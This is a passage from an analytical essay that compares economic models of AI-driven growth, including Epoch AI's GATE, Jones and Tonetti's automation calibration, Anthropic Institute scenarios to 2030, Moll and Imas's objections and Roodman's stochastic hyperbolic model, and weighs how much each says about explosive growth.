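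In GATE, the number of AI workers depends on how much computing each one needs. Matching one human worker takes 10^15 operations a year on the easiest tasks and a billion times as many on the hardest. The 10^28 operations a year that GATE assumes were available for AI in early 2025 could therefore run only 10,000 workers on the hardest tasks. Even after AI had learned to do every task, the world would need far more chips before AI could replace most people.

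### From tasks to output

Human and AI workers are interchangeable on any automated task. The model combines all tasks into a single measure of labour with the constant-elasticity function, using a σ of about 0.61, and then combines labour with ordinary capital:

output = constant × labour^0.65 × capital^0.35

The constant stands for general technology, which GATE keeps fixed. AI improves chips and AI software, but it does not lead to better engines or drugs. This removes the loop through general research that appears in Davidson and colleagues' explosion condition. Once AI can do every task, investment can multiply labour as it does machines, and growth eventually levels off at a high rate. GATE can therefore produce explosive growth, but its designers left out the mechanism most likely to make growth hyperbolic. They explain that infinite future consumption would be hard to handle in a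 model that maximises the value of consumption.

### The planner

In GATE, a single planner makes every decision for the world. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research, and divides effective compute between training and running AI. The planner aims to maximise the value of everyone's consumption over time, with future consumption discounted by 5% a year. A computer adjusts all these decisions, over a horizon of up to 160 years, until it finds no further improvement to the plan.

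The planner knows in advance how much computing power is needed to automate each task, so investing is worthwhile long before AI earns anything. In Davidson's 2023 model, by contrast, investment speeds up only after AI has automated some work. Potlogea and Ho explain the scale of the spending by noting that the world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year. Full automation would let AI do all that work, so achieving it even a few years sooner is worth many trillions.

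Adjustment costs slow the planner's investment. Ordinary capital becomes more expensive the faster the economy builds it, and this effect is much stronger for chips. If the starting stock of chips can perform 10^28 operations a year, the default cost formula implies that spending $200 billion on chips adds 1.3 times the existing stock within a year, while spending 100 times as much, $20 trillion, adds only about 5 times the existing stock.

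### The default run

The planner puts about $25 trillion into AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The *GATE* launch announcement gives a lower figure, nearly $20 trillion a year, and calls even that unrealistic. Growth reaches 23% in 2027. It exceeds 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of tasks, and passes 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, once AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks.

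According to the announcement, rapid automation lasts roughly a decade, with growth between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Even with modest returns to research, the simulated world accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

Growth takes off so soon partly because the planner can put any number of the world's chips into one training run. In reality, many companies own those chips and use them for many purposes. The default stock of AI computing in early 2025 could perform 200 times as many operations in a year as the largest training run up to then had used. Using all of it for a year would bring a single run close to 10^28 FLOP, the level at which AI starts to take over new tasks.

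The chips the planner orders also arrive without delay. GATE's designers based the adjustment costs partly on a study of 635 chip factories, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from construction to production. But the formula turns this delay into a higher price, so a planner who pays enough gets the chips in the same year. A real factory started in early 2025 would have begun production about when the default run reaches 23% growth.

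### A more cautious run

Potlogea and Ho tried to tame these results with three optional additions, which they switched on together:

- **Externalities.** Companies that invest in research keep only part of its benefits, so they do less of it. The model represents this by having the planner value research spending at a tenth of its true amount.
- **Investor uncertainty.** The planner starts with a 50% belief that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and a 50% belief that it can automate everything.
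- **No change of jobs.** People whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

World output then grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive, but only around full automation.

The first addition barely changes investment in 2025, but this is only weak reassurance because research in GATE responds very weakly to spending. With the default λ of 0.14, dividing research spending by ten slows progress by only 28%. Adding uncertainty lowers first-year AI investment to about 15% of world output, which is still around $16 trillion. The uncertainty is also temporary, because once automation passes 30%, the planner learns that full automation is possible and invests accordingly. The cautious run doesn't include the case where full automation is impossible, which could have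 a quite different outcome.

The third addition assumes that displaced workers stay idle, which is harsh because some would find other work. Even so, it doesn't prevent rapid growth, since the AI systems that replaced them are much more numerous.

### Changing σ

Potlogea and Ho report that even much lower values of σ usually do not prevent a large acceleration. The production function shows why. The table gives the rise in output when AI takes over another ten percentage points of tasks, assuming AI workers are plentiful and ordinary capital stays the same. The first three columns of results cover the model's range for σ, and the last uses the default σ but assumes displaced workers stay idle.

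| Tasks automated | σ = 0.17 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.61, nobody changes jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | 10% | 21% | 58% | 13% |
| From 30% to 40% | 13% | 29% | 82% | 17% |
| From 60% to 70% | 25% | 61% | 207% | 33% |

If each step takes a year, growth is far above normal at every σ in the table. But if the step from 30% to 40% takes ten years, the 29% gain at the default σ is 2.6% a year. In GATE, low substitutability slows growth and postpones the explosive phase, but the speed of automation matters more. The result for σ therefore depends on a planner who spends enough to automate many tasks in a few years.

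### Changing the computing needed for full automation

Epoch AI's documentation lists four inputs that seem to matter most: the computing needed for full automation, the range of computing over which automation happens, the returns to hardware research, and the returns to software research. The list does not include σ or adjustment costs.

The first input ranges from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, based on Cotra's 2020 report. In the table, AI reasons for as long as the default setting allows, and automation happens over the default range, which is 55% of the distance (in orders of magnitude) between the compute used in the largest training run of early 2025 and the compute needed for full automation.

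| Computing for full automation (FLOP) | Training run at which automation starts to rise | Training run for full automation | Tasks automated by each tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3×10^26 | 3×10^30 | 22% |
| 3×10^36 (default) | 10^28 | 10^34 | 15% |
| 10^41 | 10^30 | 3×10^38 | 11% |

A higher requirement delays the start of automation and makes it more gradual. In the top row, automation starts to rise with a training run only six times as large as the largest of early 2025. In the bottom row, the run must be more than 20,000 times as large. That is only about 120 times what all the world's AI chips could do in a year, so a planner spending trillions reaches that size fairly soon.

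The economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025), in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, tested this on the model's website. With the highest requirement the site accepts, Benzell still found world growth of 10% a year, which he dated to 2030 in one remark and to about ten years away in another. Fradkin narrowed the range over which automation happens from 55% to 40% of the distance, which moved the jump in growth from 2027 to 2028 and slightly delayed full automation. He found it suspicious that an input nobody can estimate affects the result so much. Benzell complained that no permitted setting he tried produced a future without a takeoff.

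### Changing adjustment costs and the returns to research

In the default formula, the cost of adding chips rises with roughly the fourth power of the amount added, and users can choose any power from three to five. With $20 trillion of spending, the chips added in the first year equal about 11 times the existing stock at a power of three and 3 times at a power of five. That difference is about half an order of magnitude of computing, or roughly seven percentage points of automation. Steeper costs therefore delay the takeoff somewhat, and delay it more if they also slow building in every later year, but no power from three to five prevents it. A minimum waiting time for new factories would probably delay growth in the first few years more than steeper costs would.

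The paper and the documentation give different values for the returns to research. The documentation lists an r of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. The paper gives a λ of 0.14 for both, with a β of 0.077 for hardware and 0.32 for software, which implies an r of about 1.8 and 0.44. The values differ because Epoch AI multiplies λ by 0.35 in the paper but doesn't make the same adjustment to β. It reduces λ because it assumes that spending raises the amount of research labour less than proportionally, as it also pushes up wages and other prices. Anyone who rebuilds the model from the paper would therefore use much lower values than the documentation lists for two of the four inputs that Epoch AI considers most important.

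### Scenarios without probabilities

GATE produces one path for each set of inputs. The website offers ready-made sets with inputs at their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, but the resulting paths are not the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the results. If the inputs were independent, the chance that ten of them were all at or above their 95th percentile would be about one in ten trillion.

Neither the paper nor the documentation reports a Monte Carlo study. The uncertainty add-on is not a substitute for one, because it represents what the planner believes, while the model still follows a path the user has fixed. Epoch AI said in the documentation that it planned to release a sensitivity analysis. It calls GATE's results "conditional forecasts", which hold only if the assumptions do, and warns that the search for the best plan can go wrong with some inputs.

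Potlogea and Ho write that their simulations show a significant acceleration "more often than not". This describes the cases they chose to run, so it isn't a share of random draws. They conclude, more modestly, that anyone who puts the chance of explosive growth this century below 1% or above 99% is probably overconfident. GATE is reasonable evidence against putting it below 1%, because it uses a fairly standard economic model with σ below 1, but it can't narrow the range much further.

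### Economists' objections

Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Growth that fast would require large gains almost everywhere, including in housing, in medical research that depends on clinical trials, and among people who mine ore by hand. Benzell guessed that if AI that could do any non-physical task arrived immediately, it could take over about a quarter of all work without new equipment. He concluded that, to grow that fast, the world would have to automate essentially all of it within two years.

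Similarly, in GATE's production function, raising automation from 10% to 35% increases output by about 70% with ordinary capital unchanged, enough for three years of 20% growth. The dispute over 2027 is therefore mostly about how fast people could adopt AI. GATE assumes that firms use AI for a task as soon as it can do it, but Fradkin points out that firms often spend years reorganising before a new technology raises their output.

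They also criticise the use of a single σ for every pair of tasks, which assumes that trimming a hedge can replace pouring a latte as well as any task can replace any other. Benzell suspects that most tasks can replace each other fairly well but that a minority can't and would hold the economy back, so he advises users to choose a low σ. The table above suggests that a low σ alone would not prevent rapid growth, as long as automation continues at GATE's pace.

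Fradkin gives the transcript of their podcast as an example of an automated task. They would probably have no transcript without software to write it, so automating the task has added little to their output, but GATE would count it as labour saved.

A more damaging objection is that the model treats physical work such as mining and cleaning like office work, so enough computing automates it without any robots. The launch announcement acknowledges this and says AI would probably need extra equipment. Fradkin compares building robots to replacing petrol cars with electric ones, which is still far from complete. Since the default run automates a share of all tasks, including physical ones, leaving out robots probably makes the early growth figures too high.

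Benzell's strongest complaint is about saving. The planner saves on behalf of an average household, but automation would shift income from workers to owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do. Government deficits also affect saving. He had advised Epoch AI to let users set the saving rate directly, which would have made it easy to see how much of the explosive growth depends on the planner's enormous investments. Without that option, the default run combines an argument about how AI could affect growth with an implausible forecast of how much people will invest.

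### Objections from the other side

Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thinks it greatly understates what AI could do. He says he spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections. He objects that GATE in effect ignores AI that is faster or better than people, including the possibility that such AI could build chip factories faster or find a way around the existing supply chain. He considers these assumptions "fatal". The 95th-percentile inputs produced a much less aggressive takeoff than the one he regards as the median case.

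The research equation supports part of his criticism. With a λ of 0.14, spending a thousand times as much on software research speeds up progress only about 2.6-fold. The equation also doesn't count AI researchers separately from spending, so a company that automates its research gets no sudden increase in research effort. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that a software intelligence explosion as usually imagined can't happen in GATE. Software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by roughly 1,000% a year.

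Greenblatt also notes that GATE leaves out computing for research experiments, although he thinks companies use more computing for research than for either training or running AI. This could make GATE too optimistic, because experiments would compete with training and AI workers for chips. He and the economists identify other omissions with differing effects. Leaving out factories, robots and delays makes GATE's growth too fast in the years to 2027, while leaving out superhuman AI and general invention may make its later growth too slow. These errors may partly cancel out, but nobody has shown that they do.

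### Results near full automation

Epoch AI warns that GATE is likely to predict poorly "close to and after full automation". In the model, training has value mainly because it lets AI do more of the tasks that people do. Once AI can do them all, the planner stops training, although real developers would presumably want AI that can do things no person can.

The warning affects the cautious run more than the default one. In the default run, growth passes 30% when AI can do 50–70% of tasks, a range the model was built to cover. In the cautious run, growth becomes explosive only around full automation, where Epoch AI doesn't trust the results. The 12% growth at 40% automation is therefore better evidence than the later explosion that growth still accelerates with the three additions.

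### The record for 2025 and 2026

The planner's $25 trillion is about 60 times the roughly $410 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent on capital projects in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The $410 billion leaves out other companies but includes some spending unrelated to AI. Tom's Hardware expected the four companies to spend $725 billion in 2026, which is still less than 1% of world output.

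World output grew by about 3% in 2025, close to its usual rate. The 23% figure is for 2027, so it can't be checked yet, but the default run reaches it only after two years of investment that didn't take place.

Software is an exception to the pattern of overestimates. GATE's default assumes software efficiency initially improves by 70% a year, while language models' training efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI chose a low value because it expected progress towards automating every task to be slower than progress on narrow tests. The faster growth in training efficiency therefore doesn't show that the default was too low, but it does suggest that not all of GATE's assumptions are too optimistic.

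The gap between the planner's investment and real spending is strong evidence against the planner as a description of how people invest. Epoch AI didn't intend it as one. According to the documentation, the planner's first choices can differ greatly from real spending because they are the best choices under the model's assumptions. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they also list other explanations, including regulation, taxes, the cost of automating physical work, and flaws in the model that investors can see. The last explanation deserves more weight than they give it, because investors who doubted that AI could replace workers without robots or delays would have good reason to spend much less than the planner.

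The miss is weak evidence about how much output would grow if AI could do 30% or 50% of tasks, because the world hasn't followed the investment path that leads there in GATE. For the same reason, ordinary growth in 2027 would refute the default forecast but not the link between automation and output. Testing that link would require a measure of the share of tasks AI can do across the whole economy and enough time for firms to put AI to use. If AI could do 30% of tasks and firms had several years and plenty of chips to exploit this, yet growth stayed near 3%, that would be strong evidence against the production side of GATE.

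## Models calibrated to past automation

GATE's default run simulates an investment boom that didn't happen. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) instead estimates how fast machines have taken over work in the United States since 1950 and how much growth this produced, and then runs the same process forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, provided people are not essential to any task.

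### How fast machines have taken over

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines can do a task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm switches a task to machines when they cost the same as people, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve at the task faster than people would have.

The model sets σ at 0.3, which makes tasks poor substitutes for each other. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ because they also reflect firms switching tasks to machines. They add that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if σ is below 1.

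For US private business from 1950 to 2023, output per worker, labour's share of income and σ together imply that technology made labour 2.3% more effective each year. That gain could come from people getting better at their tasks, or from machines taking over some tasks and letting people concentrate on the rest. To separate the two, Jones and Tonetti needed the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no statistical agency records. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one. Its estimates of the automated share were 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, which imply that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

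With σ at 0.3, concentrating people on 1.7% fewer tasks makes labour 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4%, more effective. That accounts for the whole 2.3% and leaves roughly nothing to attribute to people getting better at their work. The 1.2% yearly growth in total factor productivity must then come from better machines. Since capital earned only 35% of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have been lost.

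These figures are lower bounds if newly automated tasks used at least as much labour as the average human task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard. The bigger weakness is the language model's ratings. If automation was half as fast as the ratings imply, the machines' advantage drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the ratings to measure their margin of error, and they label all their numbers preliminary.

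### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti add research to their model to simulate the future. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The returns to research are one third, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy.

| | History continues | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
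|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2030 | just over 2% | 6% |
| Growth in 2040 | just over 2% | almost 10% |
| Growth in 2075 | 2.5% | – |
| Infinite income | not this century | before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the first simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The second simulation is even faster in Jones's slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), where growth reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates that growth rate to 2040. Even on this path, growth in 2040 is far below 30%.

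Growth eventually explodes if the whole feedback loop has a strength, Φ, above 1. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation based on past data:

Φ ≈ (growth in people's own productivity + automation rate/(1−σ)) / growth of output

For the historical pattern, this approximation gives (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7)/3%, or 0.98. The full model gives 0.95, which implies that growth will eventually approach 19% a year, but extremely slowly. The approximation would reach 1 if the automation rate were 1.75% instead of 1.7%, or 1.3 if σ were 0.5. Halving the automation rate would lower it to 0.57, and growth in income per person would eventually slow to about 1.3%. We therefore can't tell from the historical data whether growth eventually explodes. The data are more informative about the next few decades, since even a Φ of about 2, as in the computer calibration, takes roughly 40 years to produce an explosion.

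### Why the acceleration is slow

Better machines raise productivity only in proportion to capital's share of income. With a share of 42%, an advantage of 3.6 points adds 1.5 points to productivity growth, and an advantage of 9.5 points adds 4 points. Automating more tasks raises capital's share, but cheaper machine work lowers it because σ is below 1. In the main simulation, these effects nearly cancel, so the share stays a little under 40%. Growth can't explode until machines have taken over almost all the remaining human tasks.

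Jones and Tonetti illustrate the bottleneck by supposing that some work becomes infinitely productive overnight. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. Unlimited cognitive labour, which they assume earns a third of all income, would raise output by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3 and more than triple it if σ is 0.75.

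These gains assume everything else stays fixed, so the displaced office workers do nothing. If they all moved to the remaining human jobs, the gain at a σ of 0.3 would be nearly a half instead of a fifth. That would still be a one-off gain, but the effect is small partly because the displaced workers are idle, not only because of weak links between tasks.

### One formula, two answers

Economists often use a simpler method based on a 1978 theorem by Charles Hulten to forecast the next few years. They calculate the gain in total factor productivity by multiplying the cost saving on the work AI does by that work's share of the economy's spending.

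This approach produced Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of about 0.7% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year. Acemoglu assumed AI would affect only about 5% of output, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. His estimate therefore implies an average cost saving of 14%. If AI instead affected 20% of output and saved 35%, the same formula would give 7% over ten years, about as much as Aghion and Bunel found. Both pairs of inputs are conceivable, and past data can't show which is right because the inputs depend on how firms will use a technology that is still changing.

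### Three scenarios to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, Anthropic Institute, September 2026) builds a fuller model around the same multiplication. Charles Jones also co-authored the historical model. The new model divides US jobs into cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of workers, and all others, which AI does not directly affect. It sets the elasticity σ at 0.5. Displaced workers have to search for new jobs, and investors supply more capital when its return rises.

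| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI's share of all work | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **GDP compared with no AI** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
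| **GDP growth in the year to 2030** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI doing about 1.4% of all work. To reach 30% by the start of 2030, that share has to rise 21-fold in three and a half years, and this speed is the main reason growth reaches 15%. The model stops there. It lets AI take over only cognitive work, so AI's share of all work could at most double afterwards, and growth would slow unless machines could also do physical jobs.

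Faster research contributes almost nothing to growth in the extreme scenario, so the scenario is not an explosion in the sense of the earlier models. By 2030, AI has raised the stock of ideas by only 0.6%. Research in the model doesn't make AI better at further tasks, so the model can't produce a singularity. Korinek and colleagues instead include any gains from AI improving itself in the productivity gain they assume for each task. They acknowledge that the model probably understates what automated research could do.

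The GDP gain also depends on the supply of capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP ends up 32% above the path without AI. The gain falls to 21% if investors respond only a third as strongly to higher returns, and rises to 43% if capital is available without limit at today's return.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone and how long displaced workers will take to find jobs. They ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. The median result was GDP growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ranged from 3% to 10%.

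About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, and 49% expected it to at least halve the time. While 39% said AI would make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, 40% said it never would. The survey measures the public's beliefs about the inputs, so the range of results doesn't show how likely each growth outcome is.

### The case against double-digit growth

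In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but they think explosive economic growth will not follow. They call growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They accept that standard theory allows explosive growth but argue that it requires five conditions to hold at the same time.

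**Explosive growth requires fast automation across the whole economy.** So far adoption is shallow. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for only about 10% of the work on tasks it could do.

**People must keep spending heavily on what AI automates.** Moll and Imas, like Luk, expect spending to shift towards services that people want from other people. They also expect it to shift towards messy jobs and goods that need scarce physical inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that half of spending goes to automated goods, whose output grows by 30% a year, and half to other goods, whose output grows by 2%. Total growth starts at 16%. With σ at 0.5, the automated goods become so cheap that their share of spending falls to 23% after five years and 8% after ten. Total growth falls to about 8% and then 4%, even though the output of automated goods still grows by 30% a year.

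**A boom requires people to buy the output and firms to invest in producing it.** In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is only 0.5% higher than without AI, so almost all of the extra income goes to owners of capital. The boom then depends on what they buy and how much they invest.

**AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much economic value.** Such damage would offset some of the gains from automation, and precautions against it could slow adoption.

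Automating research does not necessarily make technology advance explosively. In the extreme scenario, growth in the stock of ideas rises from 1.67% to only 2.02% a year by 2030, partly because research still needs physical work.

The spending argument is strong because it applies even when AI is very capable. The claim that all five conditions are necessary is weaker, because the extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with AI doing less than a third of all work and without an explosion in research. A few years of such growth could happen without all five conditions, though sustaining it for decades would be much harder.

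Moll and Imas also advise estimating how rich a country will be before estimating its growth rate. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, while 16.6% a year would make a country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a useful check on claims about sustained growth, but it doesn't rule out a late acceleration. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 12 years and then 15% a year for three would end up slightly less than twice as rich.

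Moll has bet $40,000 on a related claim. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), his side wins if US GDP per person grows by less than 15% in every year through 2033. His side put up $240,000 in total against $60,000 from three people who expect faster growth, including the philosopher William MacAskill. At those odds, Moll's side profits on average if the probability of growth of 15% or more is below 20%, so the bet alone is not evidence that he considers such growth extremely unlikely.

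### The reply from those who expect faster growth

The best reply is that human bottlenecks last only as long as people are needed. If AI and robots could do every job, including building factories and reorganising firms, most of the slow steps would disappear. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes once machines do the last human tasks, so the dispute is partly about when that will happen. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will come earlier than in Jones's fastest simulation.

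Tamay Besiroglu notes in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection* that many poorer countries have had double-digit growth while catching up with richer ones. They could copy existing technology, buy machines abroad and sell to foreign customers, so the comparison with the world's leading economies is imperfect. But their experience shows that construction, training and reorganisation can keep up with 10% growth, at least for a time. The point about spending would still apply if people kept wanting services from other people after machines could provide them.

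Most experts agree with Moll and Imas on growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists and AI experts. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), respondents who were asked to suppose extremely rapid AI progress by 2030 predicted US growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. Disagreement about AI's capabilities accounted for just 5.2% of the variation in forecasts. The experts disagree mainly about how capable AI would affect the economy, so impressive new models may not bring their forecasts much closer together.

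### What past automation can show about automated research

The historical evidence is most useful for the production of goods and services. Many industries have had far better machines for decades without explosive growth, so a forecast of 30% growth needs a reason why machines would take over the remaining work much faster than before.

The evidence is much weaker for research. Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so machines in their model can't automate AI research before they automate nursing. This rules out the sequence that most models of a software intelligence explosion describe. The returns of one third also come from the whole economy, while most estimates for AI software are several times higher.

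The faster of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations is not an upper limit, although they present the two as extremes. Productivity in the computer industry grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, and the machines' advantage over people explains only about 4 percentage points of that. The faster simulation carries over this advantage but not the industry's other sources of growth, so an economy with "Moore's Law everywhere" can start out growing at less than 5%.

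Automation in at least one workplace may already be faster than the historical range. The remaining human share of Anthropic's AI research and development fell by about a quarter in five months of 2026, roughly 40 times as fast as in US private business since 1950. The two measures are not strictly comparable, and one company's research is a tiny part of the economy. But a model fitted to a rate of 1.7% is not based on any data about what happens to research when it is automated this fast, and its slow growth path assumes that research and the rest of the economy automate together.

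## Stochastic models of when an explosion would arrive

In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, growth eventually explodes unless some tasks always need people, but this takes about 40 years. Hyperbolic growth can be very likely yet slow to arrive because it requires only that r exceed 1, and the date of the explosion depends on how far the feedback is above that threshold.

Suppose AI does all the research, software initially doubles every 4.5 months and β in Jones's equation is 1.01, Chan and colleagues' central value. With their r of 1.39, the singularity arrives after about 17 months. With an r of 1.1 it takes more than five years, and with an r of 1.01 it takes about 54 years. A Monte Carlo study that records only whether r is above 1 counts all three as explosions.

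Chance events make the date of an explosion even harder to predict. Stochastic models include them in the growth process, so the date varies from run to run even when every constant is known.

### World output since 10,000 BCE

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a stochastic model to 12,000 years of economic history. He did the work at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Roughly, his model is

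growth rate of output = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is world output, s reflects how much of it the economy reinvests in productive capacity, and δ allows for depreciation. If B is above zero, a larger economy tends to grow faster, and output can reach infinity at a finite date in the version without shocks. B therefore plays the same role as λ − β in Jones's equation. Each shock affects all later growth, so a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its future expansion.

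The data start in 10,000 BCE, with an estimated 4 million people each living on a subsistence income of $400 a year in 1990 dollars. That makes world output $1.6 billion, compared with $73.6 trillion in 2019. The best fit for B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold.

Roodman then simulated alternative histories. Of 20 paths that start in 10,000 BCE, one explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not exploded by 5000 CE. For paths that start from actual output in 2019, the median explosion date is 2047. Its 95% confidence interval, 16 years either way, measures only how precisely the data determine the median. By a rough calculation with the best-fit constants, nine in ten simulated paths explode between about 2039 and 2059. Without shocks, growth would pass 30% a year about seven years before the singularity.

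If the equation is right, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. Even a 1% chance that the equation is wrong would matter far more than this figure.

Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), gives results for four versions of the data:

| Start of data | Observations after 1950 | B | Chance of no explosion, from the start | Median explosion date, from 2019 |
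|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Every year | 0.52 | 98% | 2060 |
| 1 million BCE | Every decade | 0.63 | 61% | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.43 | 15% | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE (preferred) | Every decade | 0.55 | almost zero | 2047 |

The chance of no explosion is high for the longest series because depreciation can overwhelm growth when the economy is tiny. By 2019, output was so large that this chance was negligible in all four versions. Roodman prefers to start the series in 10,000 BCE because the earlier figures are especially speculative and come partly from before the evolution of language, which changed how ideas spread.

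### Ancient data and recent growth

The early figures are very uncertain even in the shorter series. Roodman uses margins of error of 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700, and gives the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. To test the effect of errors, he also shifted the whole series up or down, changing the oldest data most. This moved the median date only to 2043 or 2050.

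The test covers errors that all run in the same direction, but Roodman's method of filling gaps could also distort the pattern. For most dates before 1500, he assumed income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death. When both series end in 2000, switching to the economist Brad De Long's estimates moves the median explosion date from 2031 to 2022. Using world population alone gives a median of 2175.

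Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* questions whether the historical record supports hyperbolic growth. Roodman replied in the comments that Garfinkel mainly tests and rejects a B of 1, which would make the growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, but that any B above zero leads to a singularity. He is right about the mathematics, but a good fit does not show that one steady process produced the acceleration. In 2000, Robin Hanson modelled the same history as a series of exponential phases, each faster than the last. *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, which seems fair.

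Recent growth casts more doubt on the 2047 date. Roodman compared output at various dates with simulations fitted only to earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, which suggests that the industrial revolution broke with the earlier pattern. Since 1990, output has been well below the simulated median.

The fitted constants imply growth of about 7% a year at the 2019 level of output, but actual growth that year was 2.9%. By 2025 the implied rate had risen to nearly 8%, while the world economy grew by only about 3%. If the whole process ran slowly enough to match the 2019 growth rate, the median wait for an explosion, counted from 2019, would lengthen from 28 years to nearly 70, and the median date would move to the late 2080s.

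*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) offers an explanation for the slowdown. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The demographic transition, in which birth rates fall as countries grow richer, broke this loop. This can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth in income per person in the leading economies over the past 150 years. If this explanation is correct, growth could accelerate again once the economy can turn output into AI researchers, but we cannot predict when that will happen from a curve fitted to past output.

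An earlier extrapolation also failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Roodman does not expect infinite output either. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could shrink as well as grow. In a related model without random shocks, he added natural resources that economic activity depletes and that slowly recover. Output took off about a thousand years earlier than in the version with fixed resources, then collapsed.

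### Improvements that arrive at random

Li and colleagues study the timing of a software intelligence explosion instead of growth in the whole economy. In their model, software improves in separate steps, with a random wait before each one. When r is above 1, every improvement shortens the average wait for the next. They use Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β and a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. They present their numbers as illustrations of the mathematics, not forecasts.

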